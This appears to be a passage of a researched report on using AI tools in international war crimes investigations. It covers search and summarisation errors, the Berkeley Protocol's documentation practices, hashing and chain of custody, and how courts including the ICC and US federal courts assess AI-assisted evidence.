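Investigators can now use language models to answer questions about a case file. A search finds the passages in the file that are closest in meaning to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The answer can be wrong because the search missed the relevant passage or because the model made claims the passages don't support.

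The best-known error rates come from legal research. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial tools that answer lawyers' questions from a database of case law, and found that they gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The tools have since changed, but they were searching published judgments, which are tidy documents in standard English. A war crimes file may consist of handwritten notes, chat messages and poor scans.

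In 2023 the ICC prosecutor's office planned to give its staff AI summaries of OTPLink submissions. Relativity, the American company that supplies the office's review platform, RelativityOne, has partnered with Microsoft to offer generative AI, though this does not prove that prosecutors use those features. Defence lawyers may want similar tools, since small teams have to read everything the prosecution discloses. The ICCBA, the bar association for lawyers at the court, lists phone records, intercepted calls and satellite images among the material that AI could help organise.

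Torres Sepulveda and Yolum advise investigators to use generative AI only for experiments or to help with technical tasks. An older detector gives the same result each time it processes the same picture, so others can repeat the search, whereas a chatbot may answer differently. This is a strong objection to quoting a chatbot's answer in a report. It is weaker when the chatbot only points to a page in a document, because anyone can check that page. The objection still applies to pages the chatbot failed to mention, since a second attempt might have turned them up.

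### When a lead does the work of evidence

Investigators use leads to decide where to look, and they offer evidence as proof. An AI output is a lead if the items that people have checked would be enough to support the case without it.

IIMM (2026) describes work of this kind, in which the mechanism compares what it collects with other evidence, including financial records and geospatial data, and considers information on both sides. But a result can do harm even when it is called a lead. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. Face recognition software had matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurred security video. The report of the match stated that it was only a lead, so detectives sought confirmation by showing six photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the same video.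 Both she and the software had picked Williams because he resembled the thief, so her choice added almost no evidence against him.

Suppose software translates 2,000 survivor statements into English, and an investigator reads the translations to choose 50 people to interview. The interview will correct a translation that makes a dull statement seem important. But if the software translates a local word for a mass grave as "ditch", the investigator may never contact the survivor. The translation therefore affects which witnesses the court hears, even though no judge will see it.

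A false alarm can also do harm before anyone corrects it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. Investigators should have a speaker of the language read the original before they act on a translation, and read a sample of the statements they plan to set aside.

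Summaries can also leave out evidence that helps a suspect. For example, a witness might describe a massacre in a 40-page interview and mention once, on page 31, that the local commander was in hospital that week. A summary could easily omit this because it is a small part of the interview, though it may be the most important sentence for the commander's defence. The omission does no harm if the prosecutor goes on to read the interview, but a prosecutor who reads only the summary is using it in place of the evidence, even though nobody will ever show it to a judge. ICC prosecutors have a duty to look for facts that help the suspect as well as facts that incriminate, so they should at least search separately for passages that help the suspect and read the full interviews of important witnesses.

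A keyword search can miss the central document in a case. On 15 July 1995 the Bosnian army intercepted a call in which Ljubiša Beara, a Bosnian Serb security officer, told General Krstić that he still had 3,500 "parcels" to distribute. The judges concluded that the parcels were captured men and that distributing them meant killing them. A search for "prisoners" or "execution" would have missed this call. Searches can also miss dialect words, which speakers use without meaning to hide anything. Searching by meaning might help, but only if the model has learned the word's local meaning. Local speakers and former soldiers can supply lists of such terms, and investigators can run the search again whenever they learn a new one.

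Investigators should treat AI-enhanced images only as leads. The ICC prosecutor included "image enrichment" among the uses of AI he announced in 2023, according to Opinio Juris' *The Use of AI at the ICC* (2023), and Torres Sepulveda and Yolum suggest that generative AI could restore blurred images if investigators are open about using it. A generative model sharpens a badge by adding details that are typical of badges. The result may suggest which unit to investigate, but the added details are not in the original photograph.

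### A false report about a Chinese ship

An AI-generated lead can quickly pass for established fact, as happened in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

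*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made them look like ordinary analysis. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the intercept.

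CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Schuler and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) both repeat CNN's account, so neither independently confirms it. Schuler attributes the mistake to the chatbot, while The Straits Times attributes it to the analyst. Both could be accurate, since the analyst passed on what the chatbot had produced. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

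War crimes investigators rarely have to act within hours, and a defence lawyer will eventually examine their work. But they also write standard-format reports for colleagues who may not see the source material. Any AI-generated claim in such a report should carry a label and a link to the original item until someone has checked the claim.

### The case for and against

The strongest argument for these tools is that without them most of the material would go unseen. Nobody will spend 37 years looking through IIMM's archive, so it is fair to compare an imperfect search with no search. People working without AI also select unevenly, starting with famous incidents and the languages they read. The ICC prosecutor's office expects its new tools to reduce human bias, and they could if they find material that staff would never have opened.

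Critics answer that software has biases of its own. Under article 15 of the ICC's statute, anyone can send the prosecutor information, and International Law Blog's *Algorithmic Anxiety at the ICC* (2024) argues that the way AI processes these communications affects how much influence victims and organisations have on the court. Some people face a barrier even earlier, when they submit information. When Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court* appeared, the OTPLink interface was only in English, though the prosecutor's office translated the instruction video into five other languages in August 2023. A survivor who writes in a rare language on an old phone is at a disadvantage both when submitting information and when AI processes it.

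Over-trust is harder to fix, because it weakens the human check that makes leads safe. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the answers, and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Telling investigators to "check the output" may therefore achieve little. It would be better to make them open the original before they can add an item to the case file.

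On balance, the argument for using AI to search is convincing, as long as investigators can still consult the original material and someone regularly checks what the search left out. The argument for letting AI decide what to discard is much weaker.

### Who else can see the witnesses' names

Many of these tools run on a company's computers, so investigators have to entrust witnesses' names and statements to outsiders, which can put witnesses in danger. In its 2024 report, the ICC prosecutor's office listed two pending cases against Kenyans accused of corruptly influencing witnesses or trying to. The court also suffered a cyberattack in September 2023.

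The ICC depends heavily on American suppliers. Microsoft and Accenture helped build Project Harmony, and Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) reports that in 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies risk penalties if they provide services to a sanctioned person, so the court could lose access to its own evidence platform even without a security breach.

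TechSpot mentions unconfirmed reports that Microsoft cut off Khan's email account after the sanctions. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court, according to Particle.news' *International Criminal Court to Replace Microsoft Office With European Open-Source Suite OpenDesk*. Since the sanctions, the court has decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a European alternative, but this does not move the evidence off RelativityOne.

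Investigators can avoid sending data to a vendor by running open models on their own computers. Whisper and many object detectors work this way, and an ordinary desktop was enough for the search of the Yemeni archive. Running a large language model privately takes more expensive equipment and staff who can maintain it, which small human rights groups often lack. These groups can still keep the most dangerous material, such as the list that connects witnesses' code numbers to their names, off any outside service.

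## The Berkeley Protocol and where AI fits in it

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is a guide to finding, saving and checking public online material so that it can later serve as evidence. The United Nations human rights office published it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Most of it still applies to AI tools because it was deliberately written to cover methods rather than particular products.

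"Open source" here means information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes a video on a public channel but not a private reply from the person who filmed it, because the investigator had to contact that person to get the reply.

### Authorship, legal status and principles

The Human Rights Center began bringing together lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists on the subject in 2009. More than 150 consultations followed, and the contributors included ICC staff, UN investigators and people who archive war footage. The Protocol follows two older UN manuals, the Minnesota Protocol on suspicious deaths and the Istanbul Protocol on torture.

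The Berkeley Protocol is non-binding guidance, so a court may admit evidence from an investigator who ignored it and exclude evidence from one who followed it. It is useful because lawyers usually have to show that an item is authentic and account for who has handled it, and an investigator who followed the Protocol will have the records to do so. Even a small organisation may need these records, because its material can end up in a court that nobody had in mind. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar passed its open-source material to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), and The Gambia relied on the mission's reports when it sued Myanmar for genocide.

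The Protocol has 14 principles, from competence and independence to respect for the dignity of victims. AI puts the most strain on four of them:

- **Accountability:** investigators record each step and the software they used, and either they or the developers can explain that software in court.
- **Objectivity:** investigators test several hypotheses and vary their search engines and search terms, because each gives different results.
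- **Data minimisation:** investigators collect an item only if they can state a purpose, need the item for it and keep the collection proportionate.
- **Preservation:** investigators save relevant material before it disappears.

Data minimisation and preservation conflict. AI makes it easy to download everything and sort it later, so investigators are more likely to neglect minimisation than preservation.

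### Hashes and chain of custody

A hash is a string of characters that software calculates from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used method, changing one letter from lower to upper case has this effect:

| Text | First 16 of the hash's 64 characters |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
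| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

If an investigator records a video's hash on the day of the download and gets the same hash two years later, nobody has altered the file in between. The matching hash is not evidence that the video was genuine to begin with, since a synthetic video has a hash too. A different hash doesn't mean that a copy is fake either, because a messaging app changes the file whenever it compresses a video.

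Investigators should store the list of hashes separately from the videos, because someone who can edit both can hide a change. They should also use a current hash algorithm, since researchers have shown how to make two different files with the same hash under older algorithms such as MD5.

Chain of custody is the documented history of who has held an item and what they did to it. For one video, it might look like this (with shortened, invented hashes):

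| Time | Person | Action | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May, 14:02 | Investigator A | Downloads the video | 7c1e |
| 3 May, 14:20 | Investigator A | Moves it to the evidence store | 7c1e |
| 4 May, 09:15 | Archivist B | Makes a working copy | 7c1e for both files |
| 9 June, 11:40 | Analyst C | Brightens the working copy | 7c1e for the original, b09a for the brightened copy |

The last step does no harm, because the original still has its first hash. If the original's hash had changed between 4 May and 9 June, the table would show which weeks to look into and whom to ask.

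### Searching for a video of a strike

Suppose a resident films an explosion at a town market, and the 40-second video appears on a public channel that afternoon. An investigator wants to know who was responsible. The Berkeley Protocol divides an investigation like this into six stages: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Investigators often go through them several times because one discovery leads to another search.

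Online inquiry starts with a written research question, a list of what is known, assumed and unknown, and keywords in every relevant language. A language model can quickly suggest local spellings of the town's name or slang for a type of drone. This is one of the safest uses of AI in the process, since a bad keyword usually leads only to a wasted search.

Asking an assistant to find the videos is riskier. A request for "footage of the army shelling the market" already names the culprit, which undermines objectivity. The investigator should ask for footage of the explosion, then search separately for evidence that each side was responsible, or that it was an accident.

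Under the Protocol, investigators record the search terms and search engines that led them to relevant material, but they need not save every result. This exception makes sense for a list of links but is harder to defend for an AI answer, because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next time. The investigator should log the assistant's name and version, its search settings, the full prompt and answer, and which links a person opened.

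AI agents, which carry out tasks on the web by themselves, may also alert a suspect or expose a witness if they message an uploader or ask to join a closed group. Such contact is no longer open-source investigation. Investigators should disable the functions that let an agent send messages or join groups, and log what the agent had permission to do.

### Deciding whether to save it

Before downloading the video, the investigator makes a preliminary assessment of whether it is relevant, whether it looks reliable at first sight, whether it is likely to disappear, whether the file is safe to open, and what duties will come with holding it. The video shows bodies, so the platform may well remove it. In such a case, the Protocol advises saving the best available version immediately and continuing to verify it afterwards.

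If a search turns up 5,000 clips, software can rank them by how likely it seems that they show an explosion. It can also warn staff what a clip contains before they watch it. The Protocol treats exposure to violent footage as a risk to investigators and recommends flagging graphic material, watching it first without sound and keeping the picture small.

Downloading all 5,000 clips would risk breaching the duty of data minimisation, because it would also store the faces of many people who have nothing to do with the strike. The Protocol favours choosing items one by one over automated bulk collection, though it accepts that bulk collection is sometimes appropriate. The log should record the model and version, the instructions or categories used, the score below which clips were set aside, and the result of a person's check on a sample of those clips.

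### Collecting and storing it

Under the Protocol, an investigator collecting evidence should capture at least the web address, the page's underlying code and an image of the full page with the date and time. It is good practice to also save the video file itself, any metadata, relevant comments and details of the account, and to record the collector's name and a hash. The platform has probably compressed the video and removed the camera's metadata, so the investigator should describe the file as the version found online, not as the phone's original.

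An AI coding assistant can write a script that captures hundreds of pages in this way. Accountability then requires that someone understand the script well enough to explain it to a judge. The investigator should keep the script, the prompt, the model's name, version and settings, and the results of testing the script on pages that a person had captured by hand. A chatbot's summary of a page cannot replace a capture, even if it is entirely accurate.

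The team then stores the downloaded file as an evidentiary copy, which nobody edits, and does all its work on separate copies. The Protocol repeats a common rule among IT experts to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Staff should recalculate the hashes of random files from time to time, because storage media decay.

AI is less useful at this stage, though it can label files so that colleagues can find them. The labels belong in a separate database, because writing them into the video file changes the original. The log should record the labelling tool, its version, its settings, any prompt, the labels it produced and any corrections people made.

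### Verifying and analysing it

Verification covers the source, the file and the content. The investigator looks at the account's older posts for signs that its owner lives in the area, checks the file for traces of editing, and compares the scene with maps, weather records and other footage. An AI assistant can suggest a location or translate what someone shouts. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne, who began verifying videos during the Arab Spring, says he expects visual and audio verification to become "extremely challenging".

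At this stage, AI mainly threatens reproducibility. Suppose an assistant estimates from the shadows that someone filmed the video at about four in the afternoon. Nobody can check that estimate without doing the work again, but the work itself is simple. If a three-metre lamp post casts a four-metre shadow on level ground, then

sun's height above the horizon = arctan(3/4) ≈ 37°

Astronomical tables give the morning and afternoon times when the sun stood at 37° over the town that day. The shadow's direction shows which is right. Another investigator can repeat each step, and it no longer matters how the assistant reached its answer. The log should therefore include the assistant's version and settings, the exact frame and prompt, its estimate, and the calculation that confirmed or refuted it. The Protocol calls for a forensic expert to identify a person by their face.

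In the analysis stage, software can group the video with others of the same explosion and plot it on a map with earlier strikes. A language model can draft the report, but the draft may be inaccurate. For example, a model given the caption may write "the airstrike" even though the video doesn't show what caused the explosion. Each sentence of the draft needs a link to the item that supports it and the name of the person who compared the two. The team should also keep the model's version, settings, prompt and unedited draft. Under the Protocol, the report must include evidence that points away from the suspect and any gaps in the data, and a fluent summary can easily omit both.

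### What one log entry contains

The following entry records a translation of seven seconds of the market video.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Working copy of the video, with its hash |
| Task | Transcribe and translate the speech from 0:12 to 0:19 |
| Tool | Name and exact version of the model, and whether it ran on the team's computer or a company's |
| Settings | Source language selected by hand; web search off |
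| Prompt | Full text, including any standing instructions |
| Output | "They're firing from the hill," saved in full as a separate file |
| Human check | A native speaker listened twice and heard "They're firing at the hill" |
| Result | Translation corrected; both versions kept |

One wrong preposition in the translation would have placed the attackers on the hill. Keeping the faulty version allows the defence to see what the investigators believed before the correction and whether the error influenced their other work.

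The 2020 text already requires investigators to record the tools they use and, for automated monitoring, the version and what they entered. Logging the output and the human check extends the principle of accountability. The Protocol also advises keeping confidential operational details separate from information the other side is entitled to see. A prompt can easily mix the two, so investigators should leave out witnesses' names and legal strategy.

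A small organisation that can't document every conversation with a chatbot could reasonably keep a full entry whenever AI affects what the team saves, sets aside or concludes, and a one-line note when it only suggests a spelling. A full entry preserves what the model produced, but it doesn't make the output repeatable, because the company that runs the model may change or retire it.

### Footage that platforms remove

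The Berkeley Protocol points out that the graphic content most likely to disappear may also be highly valuable as evidence. In August 2017, *The New York Times* reported that YouTube had removed thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria after it introduced software to find extremist material. YouTube restored some of them. In 2020, Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts it had cited as evidence in its reports and found that about 11% were gone.

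In 2023, BBC reporters tested the problem by using new accounts to upload four videos of attacks on civilians in Ukraine. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube age-restricted the same three, then removed them ten minutes later. The BBC appealed on the ground that the videos contained evidence of war crimes, but the appeal failed.

Platforms have good reasons to hide such footage from the public. Armed groups post killings as propaganda, and a victim's relatives should not come across a video of the death in their feed. Neither reason requires destroying the video, since a platform could keep a locked copy for investigators. The Protocol recommends sending a preservation request quickly, but that works only if the investigator knows the video exists.

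Independent archives fill part of the gap. The Syrian Archive, a project of Mnemonic, copies videos from social media and records their hashes and source details. By June 2020, according to Human Rights Watch, about a fifth of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued were no longer online. Investigators might otherwise have had no copies of them. But an archive can save only what somebody has posted. When software blocks a video during upload, the only copy may be on the phone of someone trying to escape.

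Removing content damages the integrity of the record even though it falsifies nothing. If a platform removes more videos of one armed group's crimes than of another's, an honest search of what remains will make the second group look worse by comparison.

### Why an enhanced image cannot replace the original

Brightening a dark picture changes the values of pixels the camera recorded, while generative enhancement adds detail that it did not record. In 2020 people fed a heavily pixelated portrait of Barack Obama into PULSE, a research tool that produces sharp faces from blurred ones, and it returned the face of a white man. That face was plausible and matched the pixelated portrait, but many other faces would have matched it too.

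A court in Washington State faced the same problem in a murder trial in 2024. The defence wanted to show the jury a phone video that it had sharpened with commercial AI software. A forensic analyst for the prosecution objected that the sharpened video contained visual information missing from the original, and the judge excluded the sharpened version. The jury could still see the original because the defence had not overwritten it.

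If Analyst C sharpens a frame of the market video and an army badge appears on a sleeve, the team can look for other footage of the same man. It should store the sharpened frame under a new name with its own hash, a link to the original and a log entry, and show both frames side by side whenever it uses the sharpened one. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum would also let investigators use generative AI to reconstruct destroyed parts of pictures, provided they disclose it. This is riskier than sharpening, because a destroyed area has no recorded detail left to compare with the result.

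### What the drafters knew about AI

The Berkeley Protocol acknowledges synthetic media on its cover, which is a deepfake satellite image. It warns about bias in software that processes language or uses deep learning. An annex lists questions to ask about any new tool, and they are good ones to ask about a chatbot. They include who owns the tool, whether anyone has audited it independently, where it stores data and who can see that data.

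The Berkeley Protocol's glossary defines artificial intelligence and machine learning without mentioning systems that generate text or images. The drafters had in mind tools that search, copy and sort. They could not have planned for an assistant that answers research questions in confident prose, or for a hosted model that its developer changes between the investigation and the trial.

The hardest rule to apply is that users or developers must be able to explain automated software in court. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced one sentence and not another. A strict reading of the rule excludes these models from any part of an investigation that might reach a judge. A looser reading requires an explanation of what the investigators used the model for and how they checked the result. The looser reading is better when a person can confirm the result independently, as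 with the shadow or the shouted words. The strict reading should apply when nobody can, as with a model's overall assessment that a video "seems authentic".

### Guidance since 2020

The Protocol's publishers appear not to have issued a revision or a supplement on generative AI by early December 2026, but they are collecting views on what one should contain. The *Call for Feedback*, run by the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center and InterJust in cooperation with the UN human rights office, describes generative AI as part of many investigators' daily work. It asks users where the Protocol falls short and where they most need guidance on AI.

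Eurojust and the ICC prosecutor's office issued joint guidelines for civil society groups on 21 September 2022 (Riehle 2022, *Publication of Guidelines Documenting International Crimes*), about two months before ChatGPT launched. Eurojust's *Documenting international crimes and human rights violations* describes the guidelines as a "dynamic document" that the agencies will update with civil society's experience.

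Other recent work is for different audiences. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises a UN human rights office report on AI and human rights. The report covers states' duties when they design, buy or use AI systems, so it could apply to a national war crimes unit choosing software, but it is not a manual for investigators. WITNESS has contributed to a code of practice on how AI companies and platforms should label synthetic content, according to its *Tech and Advocacy*. Better labels would help with verification, but investigators would still need guidance on how to document a prompt.

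The most specific advice dates from November 2025, when Torres Sepulveda, of the Human Rights Center, and Yolum recommended limiting generative AI to experiments and technical help. Many investigators already use it for more than that, so new guidance will have to specify which uses are acceptable and what record each one requires.

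## What reliability courts require of AI-assisted evidence

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no special test for AI-assisted evidence. Its judges can accept almost anything the parties submit, and usually wait until the end of the trial to decide how far to trust it. American federal courts screen an expert's methods before a jury hears the results. A proposed rule would apply the same screening to AI output, but it is years from taking effect. For now, lawyers have to infer what they must show from the rules for experts and from how judges have handled disputed videos.

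### Relevance, authenticity, reliability and probative value

*New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) reports interviews with 12 ICC judges about "user-generated evidence", such as videos that ordinary people record on their phones. One judge mentioned footage of a flogging in a market in Timbuktu, Mali. Courts can ask four questions about such a video.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to the video |
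|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the item could make a disputed fact more or less likely | The charges include floggings in Timbuktu, so the video could help to prove them. |
| Authenticity | Whether the item is what the party says it is | Someone really filmed it in that market on the stated day. |
| Reliability | How far one can trust the item, or the method that produced it, to be accurate | The picture is clear enough to follow, and nobody staged the scene. |
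| Probative value | How far the item, if accepted, makes a disputed fact more or less likely | It is strong evidence that the flogging happened but, as the judge pointed out, it does not show clearly who carried it out. |

Authenticity and reliability are easy to confuse in AI output. A technician can certify that a printout came from a face recognition program, but the match on it can still be wrong.

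### Admitting evidence first or screening it first

Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, lets the judges rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence, taking into account its probative value and any harm it could do to a fair trial. The same criteria apply to videos, documents and software output. In practice, the court lets the parties submit their evidence and applies the criteria when it reaches its judgment. No specific rule excludes fakes, but judges could reject one because it has no probative value.

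In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to screen expert testimony before admitting it. The party calling an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. The screening protects jurors, who might trust a scientist too readily, but the ICC has no juries.

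The ICC's approach prevents judges from excluding a video early in the trial that a witness would later have confirmed. It works less well for AI output, because the defence may spend months preparing to challenge a tool without knowing whether the judges take it seriously, and learn only from the judgment that they relied on it to convict. Judges could avoid this by examining the tool's method early and deciding the weight of individual items at the end. They would not need a new treaty. Karnavas, in *Defending in the age of open source digital user-generated evidence*, notes that the rules of international criminal courts contain general principles, and that trial judges normally adopt more specific guidelines.

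### How judges have treated videos and messages

The ICC relied heavily on online videos in 2017 when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander who appeared in footage of executions. He died before the court could try him. In an earlier case about the destruction of cultural sites in Mali, the defendant pleaded guilty, so nobody challenged the video evidence in that case.

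The 2024 judgment in *Al Hassan*, about crimes in Timbuktu, is more informative. The defence disputed several videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The judges accepted them because a witness recognised some of the locations, a geolocation expert identified the same likely places, another expert used metadata to establish when the files were last modified, and authenticated videos showed similar scenes. The judges at Krstić's trial had reasoned in much the same way about the intercepted request for diesel.

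Two ICC judgments from 2025 address Facebook evidence. In *Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, the judges held that messages from an account do not prove that its owner sent them, so prosecutors need further evidence of the sender's identity. In *Abd-Al-Rahman*, the judges declined to rely on a Facebook expert because lawyers had questioned him about material they had not properly introduced.

In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a Russian soldier's profile photograph was fake. The photograph helped to place his unit at Pavlovka, a site from which artillery fired into Ukraine in 2014. Two versions existed, and only one showed a number on the tank behind him. Russia argued that this difference and a slight halo around the soldier might indicate a montage. Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* explains that the soldier himself had replaced the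 original with the version without the number. In 2022, the judges noted this explanation and found that signs of "potential" fakery fell well short of establishing fabrication.

The same court has also criticised judges for being too careless. Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* cites *Ciorap v. Moldova (No. 5)*, in which a man alleged that officers had ill-treated him during a search. The national authorities never obtained the original video of the search and used an incomplete copy that someone might have manipulated.

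### Rulings on AI output

The best-known rulings on AI output come from American state courts and do not concern atrocities. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust in New York, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of damages but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot the same question about the value of an investment on three court computers and got three answers, ranging from $948,209.63 to a little over $951,000. The answers differed by less than half a percent, but repeating a calculation should give the same result. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability.

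In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant's lawyers details of the face recognition software that police had used to identify him. These included the software's error rates and the other candidates it had returned. Defence lawyers need to see the other candidates because a close second match suggests that someone else could have committed the crime.

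Parties have also submitted fake evidence. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The judge noticed the speaker's flat voice and repeated expressions, flaws that better software would not produce.

Lawyers have rarely, if ever, tried to use a chatbot's conclusions in place of an expert. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported searching for such a case in January 2026 and finding none.

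### Two draft American rules

Rule 702 covers experts who rely on AI, but it does not clearly cover a witness who only ran the software and printed the result. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. The rule would hold AI output to Rule 702's standards if the same output would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The other side would be entitled to reasonable notice.

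The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first version of the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commentators said there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said AI evidence was already appearing in criminal cases without an expert. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but held it back to consult technical experts that autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

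The committee also has a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which it intends to keep in reserve. Under the draft, a party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. At present, that party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is authentic.

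The committee is waiting because so few judges have seen the problem. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. But that figure excludes fakes that nobody noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. Nobody has established that AI produced them, and the committee heard of the case only because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

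The deepfake draft would be a poor model for war crimes trials unless judges adapted it. Brinsa reports that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata and the lack of an original file. Most war footage that reaches investigators through social media has both defects. If these alone were enough, the defence could force the second step for almost every video. Under the draft, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily satisfy that step. This is reasonable for a witness who only recognises a voice, but too strict for the person who filmed the video.

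### The EU AI Act and the Leiden Guidelines

The EU's AI Act classes AI tools as "high-risk" if they are intended to help police and prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Developers of these tools will have to use suitable training data, state how accurate the tool is, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

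The Act will cover a German war crimes prosecutor who uses such a tool, but not the ICC. The court is an independent organisation that states created by treaty, and is not a Dutch or EU authority even though it sits in The Hague. It could still ask suppliers for the documents they must prepare for European police forces. Even within the EU, the Act does not decide what evidence a court may admit. The classification also depends on the tool's intended purpose, so a program that only searches or transcribes may fall outside it.

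The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) are closer to the ICC's work but have no legal force. They draw on how international criminal courts had treated videos, phone records and other digital material up to December 2021. They were written to remedy what Opinio Juris' *Using the Leiden Guidelines to Address Key Issues in Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) calls a lack of uniformity "at best". The guidelines help show what has persuaded judges, but they predate ChatGPT and are not meant to describe current best practice.

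### What a party should have to show

The notes to proposed Rule 707 are the most useful starting point, even for courts the rule would not bind. Under the notes, a court would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opponent has enough information to challenge it.

Validation has to use material similar to the evidence, because a speech recognition program that does well on studio interviews may invent sentences when it processes a poor phone recording. The party offering the evidence should report the rates of both false matches and missed matches, since a tool can avoid false matches by missing most of the true ones. Results should be reproducible, so that the defence can run the same file through the same version of the tool and see whether the result changes. Disclosure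 should cover the results that investigators rejected as well as the one they used. Lawyers also need a person they can question about the tool's output, because they cannot cross-examine software.

A court needs less proof of an AI tool's reliability when a person has confirmed the result without the tool, for example a translator who has listened to the recording.

| Use of AI | What the party should show | Who should testify |
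|---|---|---|
| Searching a large archive | How many relevant items the search probably missed | The analyst who ran the search |
| Translating a statement | A qualified translator's version of every passage the party relies on | The translator |
| Matching a face | Error rates for similar pictures and a database of similar size, the other candidates, and evidence of identity that does not depend on the face | An expert in comparing faces |
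| Flagging an image as synthetic | Error rates for images with similar compression, and a flaw or earlier copy that others can examine | A forensic analyst |
| Summarising a case file | The original documents, in place of the summary | The people who wrote or collected them |

An archive search produces only leads, since the party offers the videos themselves as proof. But the defence still has good reason to ask which videos the search did not return.

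### How much a search may have missed

Precision and recall measure how well a search worked. Precision is the share of the items it kept that are relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant items that it kept. Suppose a tool keeps 2,000 videos and discards 100,000. Reviewers watch the 2,000 and find that 1,600 are relevant.

precision = 1,600 / 2,000 = 80%

recall = 1,600 / (1,600 + relevant videos among the discarded)

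To estimate recall, someone has to look at what the tool discarded. Reviewers pick 300 of the discarded videos at random and find no relevant one. This does not prove that there are none. If a share p of the discarded videos is relevant, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still give an empty sample at least 5% of the time comes from

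(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the discarded videos are relevant. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 videos, so recall could be as low as 1,600 / 2,600, or 62%. Recall may be much higher, but the reviewers need a larger sample to show it. If they checked 3,000 videos and again found nothing, the limit would fall to about 100 videos and recall would be at least 94%. At a minute per video, that takes 50 hours, which is a modest amount of work for a murder trial.

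The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewers recognise a relevant video when they see one. An overall figure can also hide a weakness. If 2,000 of the discarded videos are in Rohingya, a sample of 300 will contain only about six of them. Investigators should therefore sample each language and each armed group separately.

### Evidence that helps the accused

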